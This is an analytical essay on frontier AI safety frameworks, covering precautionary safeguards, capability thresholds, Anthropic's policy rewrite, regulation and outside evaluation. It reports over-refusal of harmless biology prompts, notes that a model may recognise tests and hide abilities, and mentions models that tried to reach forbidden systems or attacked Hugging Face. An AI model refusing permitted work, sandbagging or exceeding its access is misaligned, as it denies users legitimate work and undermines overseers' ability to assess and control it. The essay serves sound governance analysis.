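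It may help to separate the questions of value from the questions of fact. The questions of value are how much to spend to prevent a death, how much extra weight to give very large disasters, and how large a margin to leave. AI companies have no special expertise in these, and a public body could answer them after consultation and publish the answers as a limit. The questions of fact are how likely an attack is and how well a safeguard works. The answers are uncertain, but developers could estimate them with help from governments and outside specialists, and a regulator could check the estimates against the tests. A company could still argue that its model was less dangerous than others thought, but it could no longer decide for everyone else how much danger was acceptable.

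## What should a developer do when tests cannot rule a capability out?

When tests neither show a dangerous capability nor rule it out, a developer should apply safeguards it can easily reverse and keep testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have done roughly this since 2025, and each has applied stricter protections to models before showing that the models needed them. This precaution blocks some legitimate research and security work, and the companies have said little about what evidence would let them lift the protections.

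### The burden of proof

A single success can show that a model has a capability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Suppose a model fails all 30 independent attempts to break into a test network. A model that succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 10 per cent. To rule out rates above 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success, and even that result would hold only for the prompts and tools they had tried.

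Developers often rule out a capability by showing that the model fails an easier task. For example, a model that can't explain why a simple experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through a whole project. Once a model passes the easier test, developers can no longer rule out the capability this way, but they still haven't shown that the model can do the harder task. In biology, this uncertainty can last a long time because the tests that would resolve it are slow or too dangerous to run.

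When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether a model gets safeguards. Suppose that, after testing, specialists see a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A framework that requires safeguards only once the developer has shown the capability would require none here, but one that requires them unless the developer has ruled the capability out would require them on the same evidence. The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. Having to rule the capability out gives a developer a reason to test well, whereas needing safeguards only after a positive finding rewards bad testing.

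Tests may fail to rule out a capability whether the chance that the model has it is 2 per cent or 40 per cent. In the worked examples on costs and losses, safeguards were worthwhile if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 12.5 per cent, or 1.1 per cent if losses could be extreme. Failing to rule out a capability is therefore enough reason to adopt cheap measures, but a developer should estimate the probability before adopting expensive ones.

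### Precaution at the first level

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet found to be far enough below it. Claude Opus 4, released that May, was the first model to get them. In Anthropic's trial, people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without. The company had set its risk threshold at a fivefold improvement. But people without the model averaged 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would have meant scoring 125 per cent. If marks stopped at 100, no model could have reached the threshold. Although Claude Opus 4's result was well below fivefold, Anthropic decided that it could not clearly rule out the need for stricter protections, which it had done for every earlier model.

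Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes these protections, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3. Classifiers screened requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They targeted long, multi-step help and ignored single facts that anyone can look up, which limited the effect on ordinary users. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, stealing them would require moving a lot of data, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

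The protections were ready because Anthropic had started on them early. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected that its next models might.

Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next standard, Level 4, for Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had not publicly defined Level 4, despite promising in 2023 to do so by the time it reached Level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The policy in force did describe the biological capability that would call for more than Level 3, so Anthropic had something to test for. But a developer that has not worked out the next set of protections has a strong incentive to conclude that its model doesn't need them.

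In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although the company did not have definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

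OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Its cyber safeguards combine refusal training and classifiers with later checks for misuse, and OpenAI says it has strengthened them with each launch since.

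### GPT-6 Astra: from suspicion to proof

OpenAI acted on a suspicion about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities and confirmed it within weeks. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day. Help Net Security stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

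OpenAI nevertheless applied the strict isolation and security controls described earlier. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, including in everyday internal work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI thus uses the same burden of proof for a single alarm as for the whole model.

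The company then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, made public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by specialists, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

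On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI declared Astra Critical. It could settle the question this quickly because cyber testers can try a model on real software. In the same statement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. When testers tried to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In an exercise based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

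OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later through the Daybreak programme. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

### Below the next biological level

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had reached its CB-1 threshold for known weapons but not its CB-2 threshold for novel ones. It acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and introduced protections against both known and novel weapons.

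Evaluators can conclude that a model has crossed CB-2 only if they have evidence that it could replace a leading specialist throughout the work, so a single step where the evidence is weak or missing is enough for them to decide it hasn't. There will always be such a step because nobody can ethically test the whole process. Even honest evaluators will therefore tend to find that a model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's extra protections reduce the harm this could do, but no threshold requires the company to add or keep them.

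OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, when it had to decide whether the model was Critical in biology. Two specialists in pandemics tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, they found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. The simulated laboratory test was less conclusive because OpenAI had no threshold for a worrying result.

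SecureBio received the model three weeks before its release and tested versions with and without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Together, these results make a reasonable case that the model was not Critical. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi worries that it may have hidden some of its abilities, in which case low scores would be weaker evidence of low ability.

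In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical even though it had failed some tests. The security firm Irregular set 15 challenges that no model could solve, and no model broke into a fully protected target. But GPT-6.2 Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, and failures against harder targets do not disprove that capability.

### How early a warning must come

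An early-warning level gives a developer time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Google's alert thresholds serve this purpose, but its tracked level for CBRN threats does not, because it marks a smaller danger with its own safeguards.

If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. However, its framework lets the company wait until a model reaches a capability level before choosing specific mitigations. A developer that waits that long may waste much of the warning time.

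The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to install. One rough measure of ability is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Let *T* be the length at which a model becomes dangerous, *d* the time in which the length doubles, and *s* the time needed to install safeguards. The warning must come at:

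*W* = *T* × 2<sup>−*s*/*d*</sup>

If the length doubles every 4.7 months and installation takes six months, *W* is 41 per cent of *T*. For a threshold of 40 hours, the developer would have to start work when a model can complete tasks that take about 16.5 hours. The table gives the warning level as a share of the threshold for other assumptions.

| Length doubles every | Safeguards take 3 months | Safeguards take 6 months | Safeguards take 12 months |
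|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4.7 months | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% |

The formula assumes continuous testing, but developers test models at intervals. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and the latest one reaches 40 per cent of the threshold, just under the warning level. The next model sets off the warning at 72 per cent, and the one after that reaches 130 per cent, so the developer gets only four months' notice for work that takes six. To be sure of six months' notice, it must add the four months between tests to *s*, which lowers the warning level to 23 per cent. If its tests could also understate a model's task length by half, it would have to halve that level.

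A developer can avoid some of this by having safeguards ready in advance. Once Anthropic had built its classifiers, it could apply them to a new model without a long installation. The margin matters most for measures that take a long time to prepare, such as stronger weight security or wider DNA-synthesis screening.

Biology has no established equivalent of task length. One proposal is to add intermediate levels below the highest thresholds and tie each to a bottleneck that testers can measure. For example, a developer might promise to widen its classifiers if trained biologists using the model finish a harmless stand-in task in half the usual time, or if a specialist has to correct fewer than one in ten of the model's steps. (Both figures are invented.) The developer would then have to act on partial evidence or justify doing nothing.

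Removing one bottleneck may make little difference if another still stops the attacker. Intermediate levels would also produce more false alarms because less evidence triggers them. They therefore suit measures that are easy to apply and reverse, such as closer monitoring, better than measures that delay a release.

### Precaution or delay

Precautionary safeguards have already hindered legitimate users. OpenAI admits that its stricter default limits on GPT-6.2 hamper some research into software flaws and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, Infobae reports. The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra can also stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if software connects to the model directly, the task ends, according to Axios.

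Biologists have had similar trouble with models refusing harmless requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37 per cent of the benchmark's harmless prompts in October and 57 per cent in early November. It still refused more than two in five of these prompts in November, though many of them border on dangerous topics.

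People can also stop taking repeated alarms seriously. If a company treats every new model as High, nobody can use the label to identify the models that need special attention. Suppose five models a year each set off a two-week pause and only one proves dangerous. The company loses ten weeks, eight of them needlessly, and managers will start looking for reasons to ignore the next warning. It helps if the company publishes how each alarm turned out, as OpenAI did with Astra, because evaluators can then learn something about their tests from a false alarm.

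Most of the experts in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the August pause. But Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, argued that open-weight models already have similar abilities, so restrictions mainly burden legitimate customers. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months suggests that he overstated this for a model as new as Astra, though his argument will get stronger as the gap closes. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security complained that the companies had warned about the need for safeguards for over a year without adding them. His complaint is about acting late, so it supports earlier warning levels.

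Waiting for proof also carries risk. If OpenAI had tightened its controls only after confirming that Astra was Critical, it would have spent another 25 days developing the model under weaker ones, just after its other models had attacked Hugging Face. If the suspicion had been wrong, acting on it would have lost the company some weeks of work. In biology, proof could take far longer, because even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle how much models help. The case for precaution is therefore stronger in biology, but a mistaken restriction is also more likely to last for years because nobody can disprove the risk.

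### When to lift a measure

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It did not say which results would be enough. A single reassuring test often isn't, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A new test clears 90 per cent of harmless models, but also 20 per cent of dangerous ones. If the test clears this model, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

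(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 8.7 per cent

This is below the 12.5 per cent cut-off, so the developer could lift the safeguards in the basic case. If losses could be extreme, the cut-off is 1.1 per cent, and the model would have to pass three such tests, which would bring the chance down to about 0.5 per cent. The tests would also have to be independent, because the second and third add almost no evidence if the model can recognise all three and hide its abilities. At least one should therefore come from outside testers who use a version without safeguards and the best tools then available.

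A lack of observed misuse after release is poor evidence that a model is harmless, since the safeguards may have prevented misuse. It is better evidence that the safeguards work, which is a reason to keep them.

A developer can also lift a restriction without showing that the model is harmless, if other protections have made the restriction unnecessary. When nobody can rule a capability out, this is often the only realistic way to end a pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused research tasks one by one and let each resume when it was safe. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. By then it had more evidence of Astra's abilities, and days later it declared the model Critical.

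When a safeguard blocks too much harmless work, a developer that wants to loosen it needs a different kind of evidence, showing that the narrower version still stops dangerous requests. This was the relevant question when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifiers in August 2026. A developer can check this by running the old and new versions on the same dangerous and harmless prompts before the change, and again a few weeks later.

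A developer should also test the remaining safeguards without the one it plans to remove. When SecureBio switched off the outer classifiers on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA-synthesis screening, although earlier models had refused them. With all its safeguards on, the product had refused every request, so those tests could not have revealed the problem. If OpenAI had relied on them to justify removing the classifiers, it would have removed the only safeguard that was working. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

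## Who checks that a crossed threshold brings the promised response?

In most cases, the developer checks itself. It runs the tests, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, chooses the mitigations and reports on whether they are good enough. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but SecureBio points out that nothing ensures American developers act on the findings. In the European Union, developers still write their own thresholds but have to justify their decisions to a regulator that can fine them.

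Self-checking is a problem because declaring a crossing can be expensive. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to delay a model for three months if the model crosses a threshold, the delay would cost $200 million, and the test results are ambiguous. Employees who think the model has crossed the threshold must justify losing $200 million, while those who disagree need only find a weak point in the evidence. The company can therefore reach the cheaper conclusion without anyone lying. The incentive not to declare a crossing also grows as the promised response gets stricter, so a strict framework could lead to fewer declared crossings than a lenient one.

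### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

The best-documented example is Anthropic's policy change of February 2026. Until then, the company described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), explain that the commitment implied a pause whenever the measures were not ready.

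The pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

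Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the pledge and turned most of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard for future models and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try to match a competitor's more effective mitigations if the cost is comparable. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

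Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem described earlier, but it also cited its own incentives. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes that pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached the next biological threshold, which the company's leaders thought might well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security in that time without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack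 relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

One judgement from that period shows why outsiders find this hard to assess. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. The determination may well have been correct, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. But a company avoiding an unwelcome finding could have made the same announcement.

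Karnofsky bases his defence of the change on what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone in this situation would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance.

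He also argues that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its biological classifiers so hard to get around without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. The goal of stopping state-backed thieves had no such effect because it was so far out of reach that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

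A commenter on Karnofsky's post calls the change a meaningful breach of a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and dismissed his prediction that Anthropic would rewrite the security standard before having to meet it. He also doubts that the classifiers are much of an obstacle to a serious attacker, though he says he has spent only about five hours on that question. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing.

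Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI but were giving their own views, disliked the change at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind by pausing, keep the pledge and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its own models added little risk, or drop the pledge and explain why. They considered the last option the best.

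Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If the company had broken a pledge to pause, it would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. It will attract less attention if it acknowledges a high level of risk in a report and justifies the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing comparable reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have added some unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level.

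Companies probably do declare crossings more honestly when there is no penalty for doing so. Anthropic's later announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research is consistent with this, but that declaration was easy to make partly because it required so little of the company. A framework could instead keep the demanding response and have someone it doesn't burden decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's account strongly supports that arrangement, although he uses it to argue for more flexible promises.

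### Grading the promises

An outside judge can check only definite promises, and most frameworks contain few. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its decisions, and each of these four areas counts equally. A criterion scores 0 per cent if the framework does not mention it and 100 per cent if its treatment is exemplary.

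Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

One criterion was whether a company had justified in advance why its required mitigations would keep the remaining risk within its stated limit once a model reached a threshold. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent, because it explained why each capability needed a particular level of security. OpenAI and Meta received 25 per cent, and half of the companies received 10 per cent or less. No company scored above 10 per cent for stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse had to work.

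The companies' promises to halt development when safeguards fall short were also weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50 per cent for these policies, and most of the others scored 25 per cent or less. xAI, for example, said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion when it compared the companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. It found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly mapped its thresholds to specific tests. xAI did set a numerical target, which was for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the company did not say which safeguards it would add or change if a model missed that target.

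Companies can also change a threshold that a model has reached. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity, and the final framework, published that August, left them out. Between the second and third versions of its framework, Google DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds into one, removed their numerical benchmarks and stopped naming the councils that review its decisions. The SaferAI researchers found no clear justification for changes of this kind. The companies may have had good reasons, since early thresholds are often badly designed, but unless they publish an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a change fixed a flaw or weakened a commitment.

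The grades measure what companies have promised in public, not what they do. A company with careful internal procedures would score badly if its published framework were brief, and one with a detailed framework could score well even if it set its thresholds too high to matter. The researchers graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the company's score of 34 per cent does not reflect the later rewrite. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 per cent.

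### What European law adds

The European Union requires companies to put more of the mapping in writing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act.

A signatory must define risk tiers for several listed dangers, including biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. It therefore needs a tier for cyberattacks even if its own policy, like Anthropic's, has no such threshold. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the company's current model has not reached. The company describes in general terms which mitigations each tier will require, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

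The company must also leave a safety margin because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may understate its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. The chapter does not say how large the margin should be. As an invented example, suppose a tier begins when a model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points. If tests detect only three-quarters of the true effect, and better tools later increase that effect by a fifth, a measured gain of 12.5 points corresponds to a real gain of 20 (12.5 ÷ 0.75 × 1.2 = 20). The company should treat a measured gain of 12.5 points as the limit.

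If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or expects to soon, it must add mitigations and reassess the risk before it proceeds, and restrict, withhold or recall the model where necessary. The rule covers development and the company's own use of the model as well as sales. It is close to the pledge Anthropic dropped, but a signatory has to explain its judgement to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

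The company gives this explanation in a report, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The report sets out why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months. It must also log how and why it made each change to its framework, which would have exposed unexplained changes like those at xAI and Google DeepMind. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

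The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to add mitigations or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would allow the Commission to check every step from a test result to a working safeguard. However, neither the Act nor the Code sets a biological or cyber threshold or specifies which mitigation must follow. The chapter repeatedly requires "appropriate" measures, so the Commission may have to argue with a company about whether its tiers were strict enough. It also needs staff who can win that argument, and the independent experts who led the drafting recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people.

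### American state laws and the White House accord

US states have so far mostly required companies to disclose rules that the companies write themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report regularly on catastrophic risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

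California lets developers set both their thresholds and their mitigations, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It can also separate its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations, and the SaferAI researchers considered it less comprehensive than the company's main policy. If regulators hold Anthropic only to the compliance document, some of its best-known promises may have no legal force.

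New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also builds on developers' frameworks. Virginia has instead ordered a study of "independent verification organizations". Developers would volunteer their systems for expert checks against safety benchmarks, and systems that passed would earn a seal of approval. A seal could influence customers, but a developer that expected to fail would have little reason to apply.

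The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. California can penalise a company for breaking a promise, and the European Commission can also object that the promise was inadequate.

Whether a fine changes a company's behaviour depends on how large the fine is and how likely someone is to discover the undeclared crossing. The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical developer that would lose $200 million by declaring a crossing. If the developer's yearly turnover is $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million.

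| Largest fine | Chance of discovery | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, one violation) | 10% | $0.1 million |
| $1 million (California, one violation) | 100% | $1 million |
| $600 million (European Union) | 10% | $60 million |
| $600 million (European Union) | 40% | $240 million |

The Californian fine would not exceed the cost of declaring a crossed threshold, even if discovery were certain. The European fine would exceed it only if the chance of discovery were greater than one in three. Concealment could also bring lawsuits, lost customers and angry employees, but only if someone found out. Better checking can therefore deter a company as effectively as a larger fine.

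### What an outside evaluator needs

To check a mapping, an evaluator has to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the developer has applied the promised mitigation, and whether the mitigation works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as useful for measuring capabilities and testing mitigations. But the Forum's members use outside assessment "where appropriate", so each developer decides when to seek it.

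SecureBio has published the conditions under which it tests models. They expand on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks for access to the model with and without its normal safeguards. If it gets too little access to judge a risk properly, it says so in its public report. It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of testing, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses whether a developer paid.

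Control over the report matters as much as access to the model. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm. When it removes anything, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

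Other conditions make the tests harder to game. As with BioTIER, SecureBio withholds some tasks to detect whether developers have trained their models on the rest. Developers receive only overall scores for private tests, so they cannot work out which questions to improve on.

SecureBio can insist on these conditions only by refusing to work with a developer that rejects them. The EU's Code gives evaluators more support. After a model's release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any record of its reasoning. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. Models at least as safe as one already assessed are exempt. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded promised to let outsiders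 report without interference.

An evaluator who tests a model learns more about its capabilities than about the company's response. SecureBio could find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals and confirm that OpenAI had fixed it. But finding the gap in Anthropic's screening of its contractors would have required inspecting the company's records and systems. An evaluator also can't check security against theft just by sending questions to a model.

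Few companies allow that kind of inspection. Each year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. This review can confirm that the company wrote a risk report on time, but not that the report's conclusion was right. The policy requires an outside review of the risk report itself only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic has also removed a significant amount from the report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer, so the decision no longer rests entirely with the managers who wrote the report.

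Karnofsky explains that Anthropic hesitated to promise more because it would have little recourse against a reviewer who reached an unreasonable conclusion from confidential information. Suitable reviewers are also hard to find, because many of the company's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may be major donors to the non-profits that could do the work. These difficulties would matter less if a public body chose and paid the reviewers.

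### The improvised response to Mythos and Fable

Even a reliable finding is of limited use if nobody has decided who should act on it. SecureBio argues that this was the case in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos and with Fable. Anthropic itself chose to give defenders early access to Mythos. When Fable was released to the public two months later, officials feared that users would get around its safeguards and reach its cyber abilities. They raised their concerns in informal talks because no established process existed.

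The result was the order, described earlier, to bar foreign nationals. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them. The government could force a rapid response, but no published rule specified which finding would trigger the order or what evidence would end it.

SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology, where a harmful capability is harder to recognise and people may disagree about whether a model has it. It wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of every model it buys or uses. It also proposes giving developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit their models for testing and deal with any risks found.

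The buying rule would give the government influence over companies that want its contracts, but not over a developer that only publishes open weights. Legal protection could encourage developers to look for dangers they might prefer not to find. But someone would have to verify that the developer had fixed the problem. Otherwise, a company could gain immunity by taking a test and making a token change. SecureBio, which would probably get more work under such a system, acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who may declare a threshold crossed and what must happen next.
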